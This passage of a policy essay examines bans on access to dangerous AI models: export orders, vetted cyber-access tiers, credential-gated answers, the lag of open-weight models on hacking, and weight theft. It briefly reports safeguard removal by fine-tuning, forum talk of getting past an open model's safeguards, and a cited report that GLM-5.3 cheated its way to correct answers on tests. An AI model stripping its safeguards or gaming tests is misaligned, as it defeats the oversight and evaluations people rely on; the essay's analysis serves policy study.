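Foreign suppliers saw an opportunity. On 13 June the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, promoted a model as free of "the risk of export controls". *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser 2026) presents these launches as responses to the order. The advertising may well have been a response, but large models take too long to train for the models themselves to have been one.

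They also report that Chinese open models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. Most of that period came before the order, so the order can't be the cause. Their argument about trust is more persuasive. A foreign company that loses a supplier overnight without explanation has good reason to keep a downloaded model in reserve. If many do so, restrictions on hosted access will push customers towards downloaded models, the form of supply that governments can control least.

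Debate in Washington has since moved to Chinese open models. Some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions in retaliation for alleged distillation, according to Tech Policy Press. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions, as Lawfare reported. Export law is poorly suited to this problem because the worry is about models coming into the United States.

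### Sorting users by passport

The June order barred access by "foreign nationals", but Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign nationals, because chatbot accounts do not normally require proof of citizenship. Checking location would not have been enough, since users can hide where they are and the order barred a French student in Boston as well as one in Paris.

Ordinary export licensing is even more complicated. In Just Security's examples, sending information to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, giving the same information to a South African in the United States may be a deemed export, and sending it to a Russian in Russia may be illegal. An exporter with a few dozen buyers can look into each one, but Anthropic wrote of a model available to hundreds of millions of people.

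Business customers make compliance harder, because the provider may never deal with the person who benefits from the model. If an American insurer builds Fable into a tool for its programmers, and one of them is a contractor in Poland, Anthropic sees only the American insurer. The insurer would have to find every program that calls Fable, check who uses each one, and make sure that nothing switches back to Fable automatically. National Law Review gave companies roughly this advice in June, and warned that the rule could also reach autonomous agents and any system that passes prompts or code to a controlled model.

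Even a perfect passport check would have protected the water utility in the Heron example only from foreign saboteurs, and it would also have cut off Legion's Canadian programmers. Restricting access by nationality makes more sense if the fear is of foreign intelligence services, but a capable service could use an American's account. On its face, the order also shut out the UK AI Security Institute, which had helped test the safeguards.

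The order could also have removed a good part of the Anthropic team that had to fix Fable, because it covered foreign nationals on the company's own staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser claim that such a ban locks most engineers at American laboratories out of their own best models, because up to 70% of technical staff there are foreign-born. That is an overstatement, since many people born abroad are now citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover. An access ban need not affect a company's own staff. The model clause restricts supply to another person and leaves a company's own use alone, whereas the deemed-export rule treats a foreign colleague as a foreign recipient.

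Employers can at least manage a rule like that, because they know who their employees are. Universities, national laboratories and defence firms already follow written plans that combine staff screening, access controls and records of use. The order was nearly as manageable for Mythos 5. Anthropic had chosen its few customers one by one, so Commerce could have considered a licence for each foreign partner. But for Fable 5, Anthropic could comply that evening only by switching the model off.

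## Supply to vetted users, and who is left out

Anthropic could choose the customers for Mythos 5 one by one because there were few of them. An access ban would need a way to do this for far more people. If it allowed no exceptions, nobody could supply Heron to the water utilities that most need to find their own weaknesses, or to researchers who work on defences. The usual exception is vetted access, in which a supplier provides a capability only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic and OpenAI built up such schemes in 2026 as company policy.

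### From application to withdrawal

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes in detail one of these schemes, which is for security professionals whose legitimate work sets off the filters on the company's Claude models. Suppose a water utility's security team applies.

An administrator submits one application for the whole utility, with its legal name, address and business registration number. The administrator also shows a passport or other photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes what the team does and how it will use Claude. The utility then asks for one of three tiers:

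| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Users allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming and ranking flaws | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits flaws | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 |

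For Defense Access, the utility must state that its staff use a second proof of identity when they log in and that it replaces its API keys, the passwords its programs use, at least every seven days. Red Team Access requires much more. An in-house team needs evidence of a serious security programme, such as a recognised certificate or a scheme, at least a year old, that pays outsiders for finding bugs. Someone with authority over the target system must approve each test in advance. The team must also show its skill, for example with professional qualifications or a redacted report of an earlier test, and the utility must state that it does background checks.

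Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It reviews every application for Specialized Access, the top tier, together with the US government and sets no target time for a decision. The utility might well need Specialized Access to attack its own control systems with Claude's help, but running critical infrastructure does not automatically qualify it.

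Approval loosens only the cyber filters. Anthropic still prohibits extortion, physical damage and mass destruction of data in every tier, and its biology filters stay on. Participants must normally let the company keep their data so it can look for misuse, although some customers are exempt. If Anthropic sees activity that violates its policies, it may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion".

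Anthropic's rules for client work resemble the model clause's treatment of the security subsidiary. A security firm can get separate approval to run Claude for its clients if its own staff operate the model and the client receives only a finished report. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let the client prompt the model directly.

These checks are better at establishing who applicants are than what they intend. The utility vouches for many of its own security controls, and a qualified break-in tester must have the skills of a good burglar. Suppose 200,000 people apply for unguarded access to Heron and one in a thousand is a criminal. A check that catches 95% of the criminals and wrongly rejects 2% of everyone else admits ten criminals and rejects 3,996 honest people. A stricter check would admit fewer criminals but reject more honest applicants.

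An approved account is also worth stealing or renting out. OpenAI requires individuals in its scheme to log in with hardware security keys, small devices that a thief would need as well as the password. Both companies forbid customers from passing on their access without permission. These measures don't stop an employee of an approved firm from using its access to attack a client. The supplier might identify the employee from its logs, but possibly only after the attack.

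### The security programmes of 2026

Anthropic started by giving access to a very small group. *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5 that Anthropic did not plan to make generally available. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for their use. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anybody who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD could have used the flaw to crash the machine.

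By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose them by how much damage an attack on their software could do. For most, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

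In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing had about 200 participants, at best roughly one in a thousand of them.

That ratio makes the exclusion look somewhat worse than it was. When Apple fixes a flaw that Mythos Preview found, everyone who installs the update benefits, and Anthropic chose many participants because so many others rely on their software. A utility whose control software was written for it alone does not benefit this way. But access would not solve all of its problems, since, according to Anthropic, models now find flaws faster than people can check and repair them.

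Anthropic widened access in October. Glasswing members moved to the Specialized tier, and even individuals with Defense Access could now use a Mythos model. The price had also fallen. *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a later version at $8 per million input tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

OpenAI aimed to admit more users from the start. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a few organisations, as OpenAI later recounted. In April it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model for defensive work, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI also gave the model to the American and British government institutes that test AI. Vetted users were refused less often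 when they analysed malicious software or looked for flaws, but OpenAI still blocked requests to steal passwords or attack other people's systems.

In August the company introduced two tiers under the name Daybreak. As OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains, Daybreak Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's leading general model at the time. Daybreak Red gave approved users models trained specially for security work, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI then measured how often each arrangement completed requests for advanced attack techniques:

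| Arrangement | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters hardly mattered for these requests because Sol's training still made it refuse, so users needed a different model. OpenAI ran the test itself and counted completed requests rather than successful attacks. Still, a regulator that licenses a tier should ask which model its users will get as well as which filters are off.

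OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical for cyber-offence. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI promised to give advanced cyber access to a small group of testers first, then to a wider group through Daybreak Blue. A spokesperson said only a handful of partners would get the most advanced features, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI admitted that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

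Months later, Blue approval alone still left Astra's ordinary safeguards in place. According to OpenAI's help pages, a Blue user gets fewer refusals from Astra only inside an organisation that also has Red approval, and individuals cannot apply for Red. Even Red organisations need separate approval for the newer GPT-6 Cyber. An independent researcher can therefore get fewer refusals on several of OpenAI's other models, but not on its most powerful ones. Criminals will presumably attack with the best model they can get.

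### Biology

Access to biological capabilities is narrower. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says the company's public Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development. Anthropic worked with the US government on a separate programme that lets life scientists use Mythos models, and later opened it to applications. OpenAI's *Trusted access for life sciences* asks applicants for a verifiable identity, an affiliation, authority to apply on their organisation's behalf, and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission.

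An independent security researcher can join the lowest tier of either company's cyber programme by passing an identity check and describing their work. OpenAI's biology scheme has no obvious place for an independent biologist. This difference is probably justified, because a lot of useful security research happens outside institutions, while serious work on dangerous pathogens needs a laboratory with safety rules and people to enforce them.

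### Matching credentials to answers

These programmes mostly attach permission to an account. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes attaching it to particular kinds of answer. The paper's example is a question about which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise. A student of vaccines might ask it, and so might someone who wants to alter a virus to evade antibodies. The wording is the same, so a filter that reads only the words has to refuse both people or help both.

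Under his proposal, the supplier sorts possible answers into risk categories, such as advanced virology, and publishes the credentials each category requires. When the model begins an answer in a restricted category, the system checks the user's credentials. If they are sufficient, it logs the answer and lets it continue. If not, it stops the answer and explains which credentials the user would need. When the category is uncertain, it lets the answer continue with extra logging. The system refuses plainly harmful requests, whoever sends them.

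Wybitul would start with only two categories. Users would need no check for everyday questions and general programming. For advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and cybersecurity, they would have to prove an institutional affiliation, which an outside verification service would confirm through a work email address and an authorised representative.

Existing filters could identify which requests need a credential check, but they have to be fast, so they are often less capable than the model they monitor, and a clever user may be able to disguise a request. Wybitul suggests building the detection into the model itself. During training, a technique called gradient routing would confine what the model learns from virology examples to one small module. A gate would switch the module on whenever an answer needed that knowledge, which would trigger the credential check. Wybitul presents this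 as an untested idea. Gradient routing had then shown promise only in smaller models, and developers would have to choose before training which categories of knowledge to confine.

He also leaves open how to limit false alarms, protect users' privacy and avoid shutting out people without the right affiliation, so the word "solve" in his title is premature. His system is meant to stop attackers who split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, and it would if each piece fell into a restricted category. But the pieces of an attack on a water utility might be ordinary engineering questions about pumps and network traffic, and restricting those would inconvenience many engineers. His starting category for cybersecurity already covers everything beyond the most basic textbooks, so a large share of working programmers would have to go through the verification service.

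A credential is also weak evidence of purpose, because a virologist with bad intentions has the same kind of work email address as her colleagues. The proposal would still be useful in biology, where few members of the public need the restricted answers and most who need them work for an institution.

### Companies as gatekeepers

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Access helps organisations protect themselves, but it also gives security firms a commercial advantage, because they can find flaws that their rivals miss. Several of Glasswing's launch partners sell security products, so Anthropic was in effect deciding which competitors got the better tool first.

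An access ban would give suppliers more power over who gets a capability. Today, a firm that Anthropic turns down can look for another supplier or download the best open model. If a law allowed only licensed companies to supply a capability and forbade open release, a firm they all refused would have no lawful source. A rejected applicant to Anthropic's programme can apply again after seven days with better evidence, which is reasonable for a private service but would not be enough under a statute. The law should set the admission criteria and let rejected applicants appeal to someone other than the supplier. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing, and such a body could also hear appeals.

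Both companies have tried to help defenders who have little money. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes a package worth $1 billion in subsidised access, with training and technical help. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* offers $35 million in credits for work on open-source software. These subsidies make access fairer to poorer applicants, but the companies still decide who gets it.

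People can use open-weight models without a gatekeeper's approval, which is one reason so many firms defend them. Some signatories of the July 2026 letter against broad restrictions have obvious interests, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run downloaded models and Meta publishes models. OpenAI also signed, although The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* mentions claims that it was still lobbying against open weights.

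Gomes (2026), who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes the case in *The Open-Weight Paradox* from the position of countries that cannot build frontier models. He cites a count of public cloud regions, which are clusters of data centres where companies rent out computing. In that count, only 30 countries had a region equipped with the chips AI needs. The United States and China had 49 such regions between them, and the rest of the world had 52. A country without the chips to train a model can still download a small one, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to its own language and laws. If it cannot download one, it has to send its data to a foreign provider.

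Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative would move the danger elsewhere, because people would use unapproved tools in secret, depend more on foreign cloud companies, or turn to suppliers not bound by Western rules. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had prohibited.

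Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but neither involves model weights. The smugglers moved hardware, and the employees used public tools, many of them presumably hosted. Gomes also argues that restricting downloads misses the real weakness, because fine-tuning can remove a hosted model's refusals too, in one case for less than 20 cents. But the host's filters still apply, and the host can delete the altered model.

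Gomes's argument is also less hostile to vetted access than his title suggests. He expects a restriction that comes with monitored cloud services and subsidised access to keep more activity where someone can supervise it than a restriction alone would. He prefers to allow wide distribution of weights and build safeguards into the chips that run them. Until such chips are common, an access ban with generous exceptions would address much of his complaint. Most of the small models he wants poorer countries to have would fall outside the ban anyway, at least until small models become dangerous.

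### Amodei's position

Dario Amodei denies wanting to ban open weights, though he has often been cast as their chief opponent. In a blog post that The Decoder summarises, he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He said that forbidding American firms to use Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition without stopping criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for every powerful model, whatever its origin or licence. He also wants tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation.

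The law Amodei had called for in June would let the government block a model that fails its test. Together, the two proposals amount to an access ban on dangerous models, open or closed, that leaves all other open models alone. This is consistent with his denial and narrower than the restrictions the July letter opposed. The remaining disagreement is largely about where to set the threshold and who runs the tests.

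Critics accuse Anthropic of disparaging open models to protect its business from cheaper ones, and it does have that interest. If regulators judged each system as supplied, Anthropic could pass by adding filters, while a developer of equally capable open weights would fail. That would not show that the test was rigged, because what users receive would really differ. Keeping Anthropic and its competitors from writing the test would be a better protection against self-interest.

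Amodei accepts that open models also help defenders. His main worry is biology, where he thinks a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while building defences would take years even in the best case. Software is different because the person who finds a flaw can often also write the repair, and a vendor can send it to millions of machines within days. If trusted users get a model like Heron six months before everyone else, they can fix many of the flaws it would otherwise be used to exploit. The same head start with a dangerous biology model would be too short to develop, test and distribute a vaccine.

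The contrast between biology and cybersecurity should not be overstated. A biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as a design, and getting them takes time. Some cyber defence is also very slow. A water utility, for example, may keep the same pump controllers for decades and cannot easily switch them off to install an update. Even so, the two fields call for different exceptions. In cybersecurity, suppliers should admit more defenders quickly, before attackers get comparable models. Anthropic expected many other developers to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months of June. In biology, the group of vetted users should stay small, and open release cannot be the scheme's eventual goal unless defences improve a great deal.

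### Guaranteed access for foreign users

States without frontier models might accept an access ban more readily if it guaranteed vetted access for their own defenders and scientists, much as the NPT promised peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up the bomb. Their agreement would be valuable because even states that can't train such models could help spread them. Brazil may not be able to train a model like Heron, but websites there could host copies that someone else had published, just as a factory in Malaysia made parts for the Khan network.

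Foreign organisations already have some access. Glasswing included participants in more than 15 countries, and the UK AI Security Institute has tested restricted models from both companies. But this access is not guaranteed. A foreign power company that wants Anthropic's top tier has to pass a review involving the US government, and the June order cut off foreign customers whom Anthropic had already approved. A guarantee from Anthropic would mean little if the US government could override it, so the government would have to give the guarantee itself.

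Foreign governments would also worry about the logs. A utility that uses Claude to attack its own systems gives Anthropic a record of their weaknesses, and Anthropic normally must keep data from Mythos models for 30 days. Anthropic is developing a system that runs automated monitoring on records stored in the customer's own infrastructure. If it works, it would remove one serious reason for a foreign ministry to refuse the offer.

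Rules for withdrawing access are harder to settle. A supplier must be able to cut off a user who attacks somebody, but a government will not rely on a service that a foreign rival can switch off in a dispute. A treaty could let the supplier suspend a single account immediately, but allow only a joint body of member states to exclude a whole country, and only for stated reasons. The United States might agree to this for Brazil or Kenya, but it seems very unlikely to guarantee Iranian engineers access to Mythos.

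The offer of guaranteed access would also do little to win over China, whose companies already build strong models and publish their weights. China would need other reasons to accept the ban, such as fear of what criminals could do with these models at home. For Brazil, guaranteed access would be a fair exchange only while the ban covered a few dangerous models. If governments kept lowering the threshold, Brazil would gradually lose models it could run and adapt for itself, and would get in return only access to models on servers that others control.

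## How much harm an access ban prevents

An access ban disadvantages the researchers, companies and countries it shuts out, so its value depends on how much harm it prevents. Supply by the developer is only one way a capability like Heron's can come to harm a city.

The table lists the main routes to harm and shows which ones each kind of ban blocks, assuming that companies and governments obey the ban and that thieves and saboteurs do not.

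| Route to harm | Possession ban | Access ban | Use ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful supply to outsiders | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Theft of the weights | Closed, as there is nothing to steal | Open | Open |
| Distillation through hosted access | Closed | Partly closed, if hosts must look for copying | Open |
| Independent development | Closed | Open, but the new developer may not supply the result | Open |
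| Misuse by the holder | Closed | Open | Closed, except for rogue staff |
| Accidents inside the holder's systems | Closed | Open | Open |

The possession ban does best in every row, but only against developers bound by it, and few governments may agree to a rule that strict. The access ban fully closes only the first route, but that route gives the capability to far more people than the others do. Perhaps a few hundred employees could run Heron without safeguards, while a popular open model gets millions of downloads a month.

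### How far open models lag behind

If a ban binds only some developers, even lawful supply will eventually reopen, because a developer the ban does not bind will publish the weights of a model as capable as Heron. The open-weight lag is the time between when a capability appears in the best closed model and when it appears in a model with published weights.

The most detailed estimate for hacking comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. Researchers tested two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, to find which older closed models they matched. They gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging from jobs a data analyst might manage to ones that need an expert, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, published in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February. V4-Pro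 matched a closed model released five months before it.

AISI also tried the models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Across the two tests, the lag was 4 to 7 months, compared with the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured for models published between January and September 2025.

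AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks to draw on. The networks also lacked active defenders, so they were easier to attack than well-protected real ones. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The open models were also cheaper to run. A long run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker with a weaker but cheaper model can afford many more attempts, which makes up for some of the lag.

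In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models were four months behind the best closed ones in general ability. Its estimate in October 2025 was three months, according to its *Open-weight models*. Epoch compares the models over time using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score. Since January the open models had been 8 points behind on average, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But the scores are imprecise. Kimi K2.6, an open model published in April, scored 151.6, with a plausible range of 148.4 to 159.3, which is wider than the 8-point gap.

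Later in the year, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, and several groups tried to work out how it compared with closed models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a version of Epoch's index that covers only hacking and found GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, that index draws on about fifteen sets of tests, most of which measure skill at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software.

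Anthropic's researchers put the gap between Mythos Preview, which dates from April, and GLM-5.3 at about five months (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). In one test on flaws in Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, and has a reason to stress the danger, but the difference between the two results is small enough to be chance.

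Other tests put open models further behind closed ones. Irregular, a security company, asked GLM-5.3 to carry out thirteen simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model refused none and completed three at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open model, and it resembled what the company had seen in closed models from December 2025 onwards. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) had placed Kimi K3, another Chinese model, significantly below the newest closed models.

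The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's result. This would make sense, because a model trained on the answers of guarded models is given few examples of the exploits those models refuse to write.

All these figures measure how long open models took to reach a level that closed models had already passed, not how far they were behind the newest closed model. yaroslavvb (2026) points out in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index in June 2026, 3.4 months after a closed model had reached that score. By June, the best closed model scored 60. AISI likewise warns that its result does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

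*How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a lag of four months could be closer to eight. But the private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies, which may run the open models badly. Four to seven months is a fair working estimate for hacking, with a real chance that the true lag is longer.

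### What the delay is worth

Some attackers would use a better model if they had one. Within two weeks of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past its safeguards, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

Suppose that without a ban the company would publish Heron on its first day, and that an access ban keeps it from 1,000 would-be attackers until an equally capable open model appears. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, the ban prevents 4,000 to 7,000 attacker-months of access. If one attacker in a thousand would succeed in any given month, the ban prevents four to seven successful attacks.

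Attackers can wait, though. How much the delay achieves in the end depends on whether defenders repair anything in the meantime. Suppose the lag is five months, and defenders need five months to make repairs that halve the attackers' success rate. Over two years, the 1,000 attackers would then have these results:

| What happens | Successful attacks in 24 months |
|---|---|
| The company publishes Heron at once, and defenders start repairs that day | 5 + (19 × 0.5) = 14.5 |
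| A ban delays attackers, but defenders start only when the open model appears | 0 + 5 + (14 × 0.5) = 12 |
| A ban delays attackers, and vetted defenders use Heron to make repairs meanwhile | 0 + (19 × 0.5) = 9.5 |

In this example, the delay prevents 5 attacks if defenders use it and 2.5 if they don't. A ban with no exception for vetted defenders would therefore lose half its benefit.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubts that the stakes are as high as Anthropic claimed. In the autumn of 2026 he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos Preview had got out in April. He expected more attacks but no general collapse, and noted that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible effect. A rush of disclosures of critical software flaws followed, which people called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber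 risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely keeps to his view but admits he is nervous about it.

His best argument is that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Someone with a working exploit for Firefox still has to get victims to visit a malicious page, and then do something profitable or destructive with what they steal. That supports assuming a low success rate in the example above, but if thousands of attackers try, one can still succeed in shutting off somebody's water.

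### What defenders can do with the time

In cybersecurity, defenders can use the delay to find and fix flaws. Anthropic and Mozilla used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them highly severe, which is almost a fifth of the number of such flaws it fixed in 2025. It sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users.

A patch also shows which piece of code was wrong, so a skilled attacker can work backwards from it to an exploit and use that on anyone who has not updated. Few people had the expertise to do this quickly, but when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, the model built working exploits from eight of them by itself. It also used 21 patches to the core of Windows to build eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

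Open models can now do some of the same work. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 on Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. For six releases, the model turned fixes into exploits that needed only one click from the victim, at about $1,000 each. Attackers were already quick to use newly disclosed flaws. Digital Today reports that they used one in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in a program called Marimo in under ten hours.

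A patch is therefore much safer to issue during the delay than after it, because fewer attackers have a model that can turn it into an exploit. Software makers can use the time to clear their backlog of flaws and to get published fixes onto users' machines faster. A water utility that can't easily update its pump controllers can separate them from its office network, replace the worst ones and practise running the plant by hand. These steps don't require access to Heron, though Heron would help the utility decide where to start.

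Defenders can repair less in biology than in computer security. AISI's figures cover only hacking, and it warns against drawing conclusions from them about other capabilities. But even if the lag in biology were also seven months, that would be shorter than the roughly eleven months the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine took from the publication of the virus's genome to approval, even with enormous funding and a known target. Defenders who fear a model that helps design new pathogens do not know what to vaccinate against.

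Defenders could make better use of a few months by working on measures that protect against many pathogens. Companies that make DNA to order could screen every order for dangerous sequences and check who is buying. Hospitals could stock respirators, and cities could test their sewage for unfamiliar viruses. Screening DNA orders looks the most promising, because many attackers would need to buy DNA whichever model they used. But a government could not complete most of this in seven months, so access to a dangerous biological capability needs to be delayed for much longer than the present lag provides.

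### Why the lag limits a national ban

The lag exists even though the United States currently has no full access ban. When AISI and Epoch measured it, companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI were keeping their strongest models closed by choice. An American ban would mostly force these companies to continue doing so, and would add delay only where a company wanted to publish its strongest models.

Even then, the gain could be smaller than the lag. In the Heron example, the company opens hosted access in June and publishes the weights in September. If the lag is four to seven months from June, a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model between October and January. An American ban on the September release would gain only one to four months.

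Most of the leading open models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. An American law cannot stop Z.ai, GLM's developer, from publishing in China. If China adopted the same rule, a Chinese developer that caught up with Heron in October could keep its model and sell guarded access, but could not put the weights online. The lag would no longer limit the ban's effect, because it measures how soon willing publishers catch up, and the rule would stop the leading ones from publishing. The public would get such a model only if a developer not bound by the rule published one or somebody stole one.

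That could still happen within a few years, because training gets cheaper. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The cost of training another Heron would therefore fall to a tenth in about 25 months at the slowest rate, or in less than seven months at the fastest. As the cost falls, the agreement would have to bring in more developers.

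Hedlin opposes an American ban and wants the United States to publish more open models and make them safer. He proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards. He argues that this would also help negotiations, because while the United States has few leading open models, an American proposal to restrict them looks like a way to hurt China's industry. That is a good point about bargaining, but the plan depends on safeguards that keep working after release, and the best ones that O'Brien and colleagues tested still failed against a combination of attacks.

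### One publisher is enough

An international access ban has a weakest-link problem. If k capable developers stay outside it and each independently publishes with probability q, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − q)<sup>k</sup>

If two outsiders each have a 30% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7<sup>2</sup> = 51%. With five outsiders, it is 83%. Even if each of the five had only a 10% chance of publishing, the chance of a release would be 41%. Once one developer publishes, the restraint of all the others does little to keep the capability from the public.

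The formula assumes that the outsiders decide separately. If the first two developers would both follow their government's instructions, and there is a 30% chance that the government allows publication, the chance of release stays at 30%. A government's agreement is therefore unusually valuable when that government controls several developers.

Caution by the outsiders may not help much either. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai delayed releasing the model's weights because of its hacking ability and had security partners evaluate it first, but the delay lasted only two weeks.

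The weakest-link problem also affects the choice between a strict rule with few members and a milder one with many. Suppose seven developers could build Heron. Members of a possession ban do not build it, while members of an access ban build it but do not publish it. Each outsider publishes with a probability of 30%, and each developer that holds Heron has a 10% chance of losing it to a thief who puts it online. These numbers are invented, but they show how the comparison works:

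| Rule and members | Developers holding Heron | Chance that Heron becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| Possession ban, two members | 5 | 90% |
| Possession ban, four members | 3 | 75% |
| Possession ban, all seven | 0 | 0% |
| Access ban, five members | 7 | 77% |
| Access ban, five members with a 2% risk of theft | 7 | 57% |
| Access ban, all seven | 7 | 52% |
| Access ban, all seven with a 2% risk of theft | 7 | 13% |

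An access ban with five members keeps Heron from the public better than a possession ban with two, but slightly less well than one with four. The access ban is milder, and it is worth choosing only if it attracts noticeably more developers. If every developer would join either ban, the possession ban clearly works better.

Theft makes a large difference. When the access ban covers all seven developers, nobody publishes Heron deliberately, but at the higher risk of theft it still gets out about half the time.

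### Stealing the weights

A thief who publishes stolen weights causes the same irreversible damage as an open release. A thief who keeps them, as a foreign intelligence service probably would, becomes another holder that no regulator supervises. The access ban forbids publishing the weights whether or not they were stolen, but it is unlikely to deter someone who has already broken into a laboratory.

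Barnett, who works at MIRI, notes that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief could copy them in a little over two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, and would not need a data centre to use them. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a single group of a few chips can run it.

A company also has more than one copy of the model to protect. Barnett explains that ordinary training puts copies on many chips and saves intermediate versions along the way. Employees can access these more easily than outsiders. Barnett concludes that governments would find it much easier to stop the training of a catastrophically dangerous model than to contain the model afterwards.

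The security a company needs depends on who wants the weights. Good ordinary practice may keep out a criminal gang. To resist an intelligence service, the company would need to do much more:

- keep the weights encrypted except inside the chips that run them
- require at least two people to approve any copy
- vet everyone who works near the weights
- pay outside experts to try to steal them
- limit how fast data can leave the machines

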